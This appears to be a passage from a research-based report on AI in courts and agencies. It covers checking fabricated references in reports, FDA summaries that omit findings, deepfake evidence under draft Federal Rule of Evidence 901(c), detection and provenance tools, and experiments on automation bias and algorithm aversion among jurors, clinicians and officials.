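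NICE requires companies to declare any use of AI. It also wants them to use AI only where it has demonstrable value and adds to human work instead of replacing it. It considers language models less well established for extracting data than machine learning is for finding studies.

Neither sets a minimum sensitivity. A fixed number would be hard to justify, because missing 3 studies out of 100 hardly matters if all 100 are small and agree, but could matter a great deal if one of the 3 is the largest trial. But a review team could report the tool's sensitivity for its own topic with little extra work. The team could screen 1,000 of its records both by hand and with the tool, then publish how many relevant studies the tool missed, and NICE could require this.

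### What it costs to check references

Suppose a consultant's report has 200 references and 10 of them are invented. An official who checks 20 at random has about a 34% chance of missing all 10. That figure comes from multiplying 20 fractions, starting with the 190 in 200 chance that the first reference is genuine, then the 189 in 199 chance that the second is too, and so on.

Suppose also that it takes three minutes to look up a reference and another 20 to read enough of the source to see whether it supports the claim.

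| Rule | Official's time | Chance of missing all 10 | Finds real sources that the report misuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use only | None | 100% | No |
| Look up 20 references | 1 hour | 34% | No |
| Look up 51 references | 2.5 hours | 5% | No |
| Look up all 200 | 10 hours | About 0% | No |
| Look up and read all 200 | 77 hours | About 0% | Yes |

Checking a sample of references often misses fakes when they are rare. If 2 of the 200 references were false, a random check of 20 would miss both about 81% of the time. If the MAHA report had exactly 500 sources, a random check of 50 would have missed all seven fakes that NOTUS found about 48% of the time.

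Disclosure takes no effort from the official, but it helps only if someone then checks the report. It also depends on the author's honesty and knowledge. Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary word processors, nearly every author will have something to disclose, and declarations will be little help in deciding which reports to check. A log of prompts is more useful, as the 3M case showed.

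Full verification finds the most errors, but officials should not do most of it. Authors should already have the sources they claim to have read, so they can check them faster than anyone else. Officials can get them to do so by checking a random sample of references and penalising false ones, if the penalty is large enough. If a firm submits a report with 200 references, 10 of them false, a check of 20 has a 66% chance of finding at least one. With a penalty the size of Deloitte's refund, the firm's expected loss would be about A$64,000, far more than the cost of having an employee look up all 200.

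Software can also look up every reference in a bibliographic database within minutes. It will wrongly flag some real reports and older books that the database lacks, so a person has to check every reference it flags. The official's own time is then best spent reading the sources on which the decision depends. Reading ten of them would take under four hours, and only this check of the three could have caught Deloitte's use of Carney's article.

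An agency should require authors to verify every reference and attach the passages they rely on, and should treat one invented source as a reason to return the whole document. Courts already do something similar when they exclude an expert's declaration. Returning a document is milder because the author can fix it, and it better suits regulators, who have more time than a judge with a trial date.

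### Agencies that read with AI

Agencies also use language models on the documents they receive. In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, a tool that helps its staff write and summarise. Bilodeau reports that in December the agency announced plans for AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task on their own, to support inspections, office work and reviews of products before they go on sale. The number of AI uses the agency reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025.

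In July 2025 CNN reported that FDA employees had seen Elsa cite studies that did not exist and misrepresent real ones. The agency's head of AI at the time acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate like other language models, and the commissioner said that staff did not have to use it. Newer models guess less often, but the FDA has not published an error rate for Elsa's summaries.

A reviewer can check a false statement in a summary by opening the page it came from, but an omission is harder to find. If Elsa summarised a 3,000-page application and left out a cluster of liver injuries, a reviewer could check every sentence of the summary, find them all true, and still not learn of the injuries. The company would not know about the omission either, because it does not see the summary. To measure such omissions, the FDA could run Elsa on old applications in which its reviewers found serious safety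 problems, and count how many of those problems the summaries mention.

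## Recordings and documents that may have been faked with AI

An official can check whether a cited paper exists by looking it up, but no catalogue lists every genuine voicemail, photograph or text message. A court that doubts one of these has to find out where it came from. US federal courts require very little proof of its origin before a jury sees or hears it.

### The low bar in Rule 901(a)

Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party authenticating an item to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party claims it is.

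Suppose a woman sues her former husband for harassment and offers a voicemail in which a man threatens her. She testifies that she recognises the voice as his, and he denies making the call. Even if the judge thinks there is only a 40% chance that the voicemail is genuine, the judge would normally have to admit it because a jury could reasonably believe her.

This low bar did little harm while forgery was difficult. In an essay reproduced by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the law professor Edward Cheng notes that good fakes used to take specialised software, skill and time, and people could easily spot bad ones. Now almost anyone can make a convincing fake. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice with free or cheap software, use it to fake a threat, and take the recording to any courthouse. He said judges would sign a restraining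 order "every single time".

Cheap voice cloning also weakens the usual proof, which is testimony from someone who knows the voice. Suppose the woman would recognise her former husband's real voice 95% of the time and a human impersonator would fool her 5% of the time. Her testimony then has a likelihood ratio of 19. If a cloned voice would fool her 80% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.2. Her testimony then barely helps distinguish a real recording from a clone, and it doesn't help at all if she made the fake herself.

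Courts still accept testimony from people who know a speaker's voice as a way to authenticate a recording. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a defendant said that a recorded phone call was a deepfake. A federal court in Virginia held that the plaintiff had authenticated it by calling a witness who knew the defendant's voice.

Cheng thinks the rules can stay as they are. He expects jurors to trust recordings less if fakes become common, and cross-examination and experts to deal with any remaining problems, as they do with unreliable eyewitnesses. Capra, the Committee's Reporter, replied that fakes would fool many jurors before they adjusted. General distrust would also hurt people with genuine recordings, because jurors would discount those too.

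### What draft Rule 901(c) would change

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published its working draft of a new, two-step Rule 901(c) in its May 2026 report but has not approved the draft.

First, the party challenging an item must present evidence sufficient to support a finding that generative AI fabricated it, in whole or in part. This is the same low standard that Rule 901(a) sets for the proponent. If the challenger meets it, the proponent must then persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. The judge who gave the voicemail a 40% chance of being genuine would now exclude it.

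According to the draft note, a witness's knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at the second step, because a good fake can fool the witness. The woman might instead produce her phone for examination, or phone company records showing a call from her former husband's number. If she succeeded, he could still tell the jury that the voicemail was fake.

The challenger must also give reasonable notice before trial of the plan to call a recording fake, so that the proponent has time to respond. Courts already require parties to disclose the recordings themselves. Capra considered a fixed deadline, such as 30 days before trial, but thought courts would routinely excuse late notice because people discover signs of fakery at unpredictable times. The judge could waive notice, for example when a party first produces a video during the trial to contradict a witness.

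The draft covers only generative AI. The law professor Rebecca Delfino persuaded the Committee that the broader term "artificial intelligence" would include harmless tools such as sharpening filters. But a video faked with ordinary editing software does the same damage, and its proponent would have to meet only the low standard. The challenger may also not know which kind of software the forger used. A rule covering any digital fabrication would avoid both problems, and the two-step structure would still protect recordings that nobody had a good reason to doubt.

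### Why "it's a deepfake" is not enough

Without the first step, a party could make an opponent pay for an expert on every recording just by calling it fake. Even a weak claim can take a lot of work to reject. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing a casino said someone had inserted speech into the footage of his encounter with its guards, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the video. The police submitted sworn statements, the casino submitted sworn statements from a forensic analyst, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim.

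New York's highest court took a different approach in *Matter of M.S.* (2026), a family case about videos that seemed to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The court held, by four votes to three, that the videos had not been properly authenticated. The majority noted that someone who had had custody of them was technically skilled. It was not persuaded by the fact that the furniture matched the real room, because forgers often start with real footage. In dissent, Judge Singas cited the Committee's draft and objected that the majority had relied on a guess. She feared that any litigant could now demand expert proof by alleging a deepfake.

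The majority was right about the furniture. But a person's technical skill shows only that they could have made a fake, which more and more people can do. Under the draft rule, the challenger would have needed evidence that someone had actually made one.

It is less clear how much evidence would be enough. The husband could argue that his sworn denial satisfies the first step by itself, because it is evidence that a jury might believe. The draft note does not settle this, and federal judges disagree. Of the 679 judges in the Federal Judicial Center's survey who had never faced a deepfake challenge, about 42% would first require some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, 35% would accept a reasoned argument, and 3% would want an expert.

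In *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, the technology commentator Brinsa (2026) describes a list Capra proposed in September of facts that could support a challenge. The list includes missing metadata (details a device stores with a file, such as the time and model), inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the file, and evidence that contradicts the recording. By Brinsa's count, a person could see or hear at most two of the eight items in the recording.

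Some signs of faking are also common in genuine files. According to EconoTimes' *Grossman Says Court AI Tool Failed to Produce Useful Results* (2026), online sharing can compress images and strip their metadata, and the original may be gone by the time of a hearing. If 90% of fakes and 60% of genuine files lacked metadata, a fake would be only 1.5 times as likely as a genuine file to lack it. Judges should therefore be slow to accept missing metadata alone as enough to pass the first step, or that step would stop very few challenges.

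### Fifteen judges and a false indictment

The Federal Judicial Center surveyed judges in January 2026, and 931 replied, a response rate of 45%. Only 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and ten of them had seen this happen once.

Four judges gave enough detail for the researchers to find their cases. One dispute was only about a zoomed-in clip. In another, the expert's report was late, so the court never decided the point. The court file for a third contained nothing about the dispute.

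The fourth was *United States v. Hernandez*, in the Western District of Texas. A grand jury indicted an innocent person because an informant had given the government false audiovisual evidence. Prosecutors later asked the court to dismiss the case without explaining why, and the details emerged in open court only in January 2026, when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. The researchers do not say whether the informant used AI, so it is uncertain whether draft Rule 901(c) would have covered the recordings. The rule probably would not have prevented the indictment, since grand juries hear evidence without a judge ruling on its admissibility.

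In May the Committee decided that an amendment was not warranted for now because courts had reported so few cases, but it plans to keep a draft ready in case that changes. The views of judges with experience give some support for waiting. Only five of those 15 judges wanted to amend the rules, compared with 55% of the judges without experience. Fifteen is a tiny group, but these judges had at least tried to manage with the existing rules.

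A lack of cases could also mean that successful fakes go unchallenged. A survey of challenges misses fakes that nobody questioned and includes genuine recordings wrongly called fake, so it does not measure how many fakes reach court. Federal judges also hear few family disputes, where the problem may be worse. In Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts*, Justice Presser described AI-generated chains of threatening texts as a serious problem in family law.

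Delay also means going longer without a rule. Capra calculated in April that a rule published for comment this spring could not take effect before December 2028, and the Committee could have withdrawn it if no problem appeared. That date has slipped by at least a year. According to Brinsa, Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the Committee, said a year's delay was reasonable in order to get the rule right.

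The present evidence is not enough to decide between the two readings, because nobody has looked for undetected fakes. The Federal Judicial Center could have forensic examiners check a random sample of recordings from finished cases against the devices that supposedly made them. If 300 checks found no fakes, fakes would probably make up less than 1% of such recordings, at least among those whose devices still exist.

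### Can people or software spot a fake?

Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to judge whether each of 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text was authentic or AI-generated. Overall, the participants did slightly worse than chance. They scored at chance on images and audio, and below it on video and text. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reproduces the researchers' summary of the study.

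Participants were also too ready to accept fake images and audio as genuine and to dismiss genuine video and text as fake. Legal training did not help, and participants were most confident about the type of material they judged least accurately.

The test had only 28 items, so the exact scores depend heavily on which examples the researchers chose. It also left out evidence about where a recording came from, which jurors would hear. But the result undermines one of Capra's arguments for Rule 901(c), that judges will recognise fakes better than jurors because they see more of them. The rule's real advantage is that a judge can order an examination of the phone before the jury hears the recording.

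Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would keep the draft's second step but make the first easier. A challenger would need only a specific, articulable reason to believe that AI had generated or materially altered the item. This would help challengers who can't afford an expert, but also let through more weak challenges.

A judge who asks a chatbot whether a video was made with AI may get the wrong answer. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, removed the watermarks from 20 videos made with OpenAI's Sora and showed them to three chatbots. Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. These chatbots were not built as forensic tools, and newer versions may do better.

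Specialised tools have trouble too. Maura Grossman co-directs a Canadian project to build a free detector for courts. The detector combines several algorithms, which vote on whether AI made an item. Grossman said that she had tried it twice in real situations, and that both times the algorithms were too divided to be helpful (Loriggio, 2026, *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'*). Two attempts show little about how often the detector will fail, and a split vote is less misleading than a confident mistake.

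A detector's flag is weaker evidence when fakes are rare, as the benefits agency's fraud flag was when fraud was rare. If a detector caught 90% of fakes and wrongly flagged 10% of genuine recordings, and 1% of recordings were fake, only about 8% of the flagged recordings would be fake. In that situation, a flag alone should not satisfy the first step of Rule 901(c). If other evidence had already put the probability of fakery at 50%, the same flag would raise it to 90%.

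### Records of where a file came from

Provenance records offer a way to check a file without judging whether it looks fake. The C2PA standard, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a cryptographically signed record to a file. The record can show which device took a photograph, when, and what edits followed. Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon have joined this or related efforts.

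Most photographs that people submit as evidence have no such record, so its absence proves little. An accurate record can also mislead. Lars Daniel, a digital forensics expert, points out that someone can photograph an AI-generated image on a screen, and the camera will record a new, genuine-looking photograph. He prefers to examine the source device, where a real picture is normally stored among thousands of others with consistent timestamps and system records.

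AI companies also put watermarks in what their models produce, but free tools can remove some of them. At the Committee's meeting in Boston in October, Shira Anderson of OpenAI said that each company has its own system and that none will become completely reliable. She also doubted that any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in future. Her forecast favours provenance, the approach she helps to develop at OpenAI, but it is consistent with the results of the detection tests.

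Relying on provenance favors parties that control their own recording systems. In *DeMissie*, the police and the casino could easily supply statements about their cameras. The woman with the voicemail might have replaced her phone, and would depend on a phone company having kept its records. Judges could reduce this imbalance by ordering both sides to preserve devices and original files as soon as anyone raises a doubt about authenticity.

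A 2025 Louisiana law requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. Asking a client for the original phone costs far less than a court-ordered expert examination. But the duty does not apply to people without lawyers, such as the *Mendones* plaintiffs.

### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

People can also use the existence of deepfakes to deny real evidence. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2018. According to National Magazine, two defendants on trial over the January 6 riot at the US Capitol suggested that AI could have made the video of them there. The finding that people too readily dismiss genuine video suggests such claims could sometimes work.

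Draft Rule 901(c) does not directly stop a lawyer from telling jurors that nobody can trust a video any more. The draft note relies on judges' existing powers instead. In one case, an appeals court agreed that a judge could exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages at issue. In another, a court overturned a judgment for the defence after the defence lawyer had baselessly called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured". But judges don't always step in. In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa sexual abuse case, the defendant argued throughout the trial, without evidence, that a video might be a deepfake.

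In October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, released guidance on evidence that may have been faked with AI. Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that the guidance creates no new law. Under the guidance, judges should not accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, nor should they dismiss it without consideration. A challenge needs support, such as unexplained edits, missing originals or a reason for someone to fabricate the evidence.

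The guidance refers to two Ontario decisions from 2025. In *R. v. Medow*, a man was accused of impersonating a police officer and of obstructing and injuring an officer during a traffic stop. CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026) reports that the officer's body camera and the camera in his car both recorded the encounter. The judge accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected the man's unsupported claims about the footage. Two cameras make such a claim harder to believe, because a forger would have had to alter both recordings consistently. In *R. v. Cheng*, the court accepted that electronic records might have been manipulated and treated this as a reason to weigh the exhibits carefully.

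The Council also advises judges to ask who can vouch for a recording. A witness who says "I received this video from another person" shows only that they have the file. Storage logs can show that nobody changed a file after it was saved, but not that the events in it happened. The Council considers commercial detectors useful for screening but not reliable enough to settle whether a recording is real. If a party relies on a detector, the Council wants expert evidence on its methods and error rates.

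Unlike draft Rule 901(c), the Canadian guidance does not raise the standard of proof once a challenger has produced evidence. A court may still admit a doubtful recording and give it less weight, which works better in trials by judge alone than in jury trials. Ontario may soon have firmer rules for civil cases. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules covering deepfakes and expected to have the text ready in November.

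## How judges, jurors and officials weigh AI evidence

The Canadian guidance lets a judge admit a doubtful recording and give it less weight, which assumes that judges can discount something they have just watched. In May 2025 an Arizona judge watched a video that began with a disclosure that it was AI-generated, and he still treated its words as those of the dead man it depicted.

### The Arizona victim video

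Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother, speaking in a copy of his voice, forgave Horcasitas in words she had written. Judge Todd Lang said "I loved that AI", called the forgiveness genuine, and sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years.

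Relatives can usually address a judge at sentencing without meeting the rules that govern evidence at trial, and the defence didn't object, so nobody asked whether the video was reliable. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that Wales intended the video to sway the judge but did not regard it as evidence.

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld a manslaughter conviction but threw out the sentence because an AI video of the victim was not reliable (CBS News, *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*). The court accepted the real footage in the video but objected to the synthetic part, which presented his sister's beliefs about him as his own statements (Brown, 2026, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*). The judges added that "No disclaimer could cure that error" (quoted in Bot Mutiny,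 2026, *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence*).

It is hard to say how the video affected the sentence. Forgiveness ought to favour a shorter term, but Lang gave Horcasitas more than the nine years prosecutors had requested. The video may have made the killing seem worse by showing a likeable victim, or Lang may have been responding to the family, who had asked for the maximum. The appeals court admitted that the record did not show exactly how Lang had used the video.

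Gault reports that Lang will also decide the new sentence, and that Wales is prepared to read the same words aloud herself. Even if Lang chose 10.5 years again, that would not prove the video made no difference, because he has already seen it.

### Following a machine that is wrong

A person who checks AI output can make two opposite mistakes. Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow a machine that is wrong, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is discarding a machine's output when it is right.

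Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases. A reviewer who catches and corrects half of its 10 mistakes adds 5 right answers. But if the reviewer also overrules more than 5 of the 90 right answers, or 1 in 18, the results are worse than if nobody had checked.

Doctors often miss an AI system's mistakes. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

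Pathologists did better in a 2025 experiment by Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. The 28 participants estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but the researchers found a 7% rate of automation bias, which they defined as abandoning a good estimate for a bad one. The two rates are not directly comparable because the tasks and measures differed, but making their own estimates before seeing the AI's may have protected the pathologists.

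Police who use face recognition usually see the program's answer before they compare the faces themselves. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants compared a suspect's photograph with three candidates, each with a randomly assigned confidence score. Participants tended to think that the candidate with the highest score looked most like the suspect. A person who confirms a match after seeing the score is therefore not giving an independent opinion.

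In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on his lawn in front of his wife and daughters after a face recognition program wrongly linked him to a theft. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* reports that officers showed him a document marked "felony warrant" without explaining it. Several people could have noticed the mistake before the arrest.

The best evidence that officials can resist a wrong score comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer a child protection hotline see a risk score for each family and decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Staff could compare the score with the family's records and the caller's account, whereas a juror who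 hears a DNA program's likelihood ratio has no similar information to check it against.

### Discarding a machine that is right

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between relying on a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, with money at stake. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

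A lawyer could exploit this by showing jurors one vivid example of a program contradicting itself. That could lead them to dismiss the program even if it is usually right, though they might forgive the same lapse in a human expert.

Mock jurors show less sign of aversion. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, asked Japanese adults to decide between prison and a suspended sentence for a woman who had killed her husband. A judge and an AI always gave opposite recommendations, and the researchers varied which one recommended prison. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

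Their answers depended heavily on the facts, averaging 3.43 if the husband had been violent and 5.20 if he had merely been ill. Whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no detectable difference. A second experiment, about a man who killed his terminally ill mother, gave the same result.

The researchers conclude that jurors may treat an AI's opinion much like a judge's. But participants who ignored both would have produced the same result, and the experiment had no control group without a recommendation. It also tested advice on sentencing, which is a moral judgment, rather than evidence about a fact.

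### Explanations and stated error rates

In one study, explanations of an AI model's output did little to help clinicians spot its errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A sound AI model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. When clinicians also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

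Jurors may respond to how satisfying an explanation feels. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three mock jury studies in which 1,853 people evaluated a human expert's testimony about DNA left by touch. Only jurors' satisfaction with the explanation consistently predicted how expert they thought the witness was, and that perceived expertise predicted their verdicts. The expert's education, gender and hands-on contact with the evidence had no consistent effect.

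Rule 707's reliance on an expert's explanation is awkward because a clear account of how a developer trained a face recognition program could satisfy jurors whether the program was wrong once in 1,000 searches or once in five. The judge therefore has to examine the validation studies before the jury hears the explanation.

Telling jurors a method's error rate can make them more cautious, but the effect depends on the method. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, gave 897 mock jurors written testimony about either fingerprints or a new voice comparison technique. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times as high with fingerprints. Telling jurors the error rate reduced guilty votes in the fingerprint cases but made little difference in the voice cases, because jurors already doubted voice comparison.

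The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, describes another experiment in which an expert conceded that the analysis might contain errors. The concession reduced the value that mock jurors placed on bite-mark evidence but did not have the same effect for fingerprints. Because the two studies disagree on which evidence a warning affects, neither is a safe basis for predicting how jurors would react to an error rate for AI.

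### The limiting instruction

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules suggests that judges warn jurors that a machine's output can be wrong. Such a warning is a limiting instruction, a direction from the judge about how jurors may use a piece of evidence. The Committee's draft note cites no experiment showing that such a warning works.

A general warning about AI evidence applies to every tool, so it cannot help jurors tell an accurate one from an inaccurate one. Jurors would hear the same warning about the benefits agency's fraud tool whether its false positive rate was 2% or 20%. If the warning made them give all AI evidence half as much weight, they would undervalue the tool if it was accurate and might still overvalue it if it was not. The Cyberjustice Laboratory, in an account of a discussion about AI in court, notes that jurors may either over-trust AI output or dismiss it. A general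 warning can only push them in one direction.

A judge could tell jurors what the tests showed, for example that a face recognition program picked the wrong person in 20 of 100 searches on images as poor as the one in the case. That would at least give jurors a reason to treat programs with different error rates differently. If nobody can supply such a figure, the evidence probably should not have reached the jury.

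The Arizona ruling also suggests that warnings have limits, since a disclosure at the start of the video did not stop Lang from hearing it as the victim's voice. However, the appeals court was deciding whether the sentencing was fair, and one judge's reaction does not show how well disclaimers work in general.

### Opposing experts

A defence expert seems to affect how jurors weigh fingerprint evidence more than a warning or hostile questioning does. *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence* reports that cross-examination meant to expose weaknesses in fingerprint evidence had no effect on how much weight people gave it. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett tested rebuttal experts in a mock robbery trial with 1,716 adults eligible for jury service. CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, says their results show that rebuttal testimony could teach jurors about the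 limits of fingerprint evidence more reliably than cross-examination.

If the same holds for AI, the Committee may be worrying too much about how losing cross-examination affects the weight of the evidence. Questioning still brings out facts, as it did with Cybercheck's founder and with Ranson, the expert who used Copilot.

Rebuttal experts cost money and need proper disclosure, which the Post Office did not give Seema Misra's expert. A right to an expert is therefore of little use without access to the system or its test results, and courts would have to pay for experts when defendants cannot afford them.

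### Judging before seeing the output

Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the AI's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), participants read witness testimony and estimated the probability that several defendants were guilty, with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, especially if they saw it before making their own estimate.

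In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. Committing to an answer seems to make people more stubborn, which reduces automation bias but increases algorithm aversion. Asking for a provisional answer therefore makes most sense where the tool is not much more accurate than the person, or where a mistake by the tool would do serious harm.

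If an agency records each reviewer's answer before they see the tool's, along with the tool's answer and the final one, it can later check a sample of cases against the truth. It can then count how often reviewers abandoned a right answer after seeing the tool's and how often they corrected a wrong one. Without the first answers, an agency whose staff agree with the tool 95% of the time can't tell whether they are checking its answers or copying them.

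Jurors can't vote before they hear the evidence, so this remedy suits regulators, laboratories and benefits offices better than trials.

### Naming a responsible person

Many rules make a person answerable for what the AI produces, which can change behaviour if the person answers for the right thing. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, had students do a simulated flying task with a computer aid that sometimes failed. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than students who answered for other things, such as speed. An official whose manager counts only closed cases is in the same position as the students who answered for other things.

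Responsibility also needs power. The pathologist who answers for an AIM-NASH reading can seldom change the tool's score.

When no named person is responsible for an AI system's output, people can blame the wrong party. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 199 mock jurors divided fault for an injury among the victim, the company that deployed an AI system, its user and the AI itself. A third of them assigned some blame to the AI. When the researchers explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, much of that blame moved to the victim and the user. The experiment covered injury claims, not disputes about evidence, but a claimant harmed by a wrong risk score could face the same reaction.

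### From mock trials to real decisions

Mock trials can show whether changing the evidence changes people's judgments, because researchers assign participants to groups at random and alter one thing at a time. They are much worse at predicting how many real juries would convict, because most participants read a short summary alone at a computer and their verdicts have no real consequences.

Deliberation also affects how jurors weigh evidence. In another experiment that the National Institute of Justice describes, the possibility of evidence favouring the defendant hardly influenced mock jurors at first, but it became more influential as they talked. An online study that records only jurors' first answers would have missed this. *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016) came closer to a real trial by pairing an online experiment with a realistic simulation using actual jurors or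 people eligible to serve.

Inattentive participants are another weakness of the experiments. In Watamura and colleagues' first experiment, 948 of 1,735 participants got at least one of three simple questions about the case wrong. The main analysis excluded them, but courts do not screen jurors this way. In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023), mock jurors rated bullet-matching testimony as highly reliable whether or not the examiner had used an algorithm. Because nearly all ratings were near the top of the scale, the researchers could not tell whether the algorithm made a difference.

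*Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) compared language models playing jurors with human mock jurors and found that the models did not reproduce the humans' judgments, so simulated jurors cannot simply replace people.

The experiments on doctors have a different bias. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 50 suggestions wrong, far more than a good tool would. Radiologists who see one mistake a month may be less alert than those who see one every few minutes, so they may catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in the laboratory.

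Before it adopts a rule, the Committee could fill the most obvious gap in the research by testing whether the suggested warning helps jurors distinguish an accurate face-matching program from an inaccurate one. Giffin, who co-wrote the study of expert explanations, works at the Federal Judicial Center, which could run the test. It could give mock juries a face match from one of the two programs, with the warning, with a stated error rate, or with neither. If the warning lowered convictions equally for both programs, it would not be helping jurors distinguish them.
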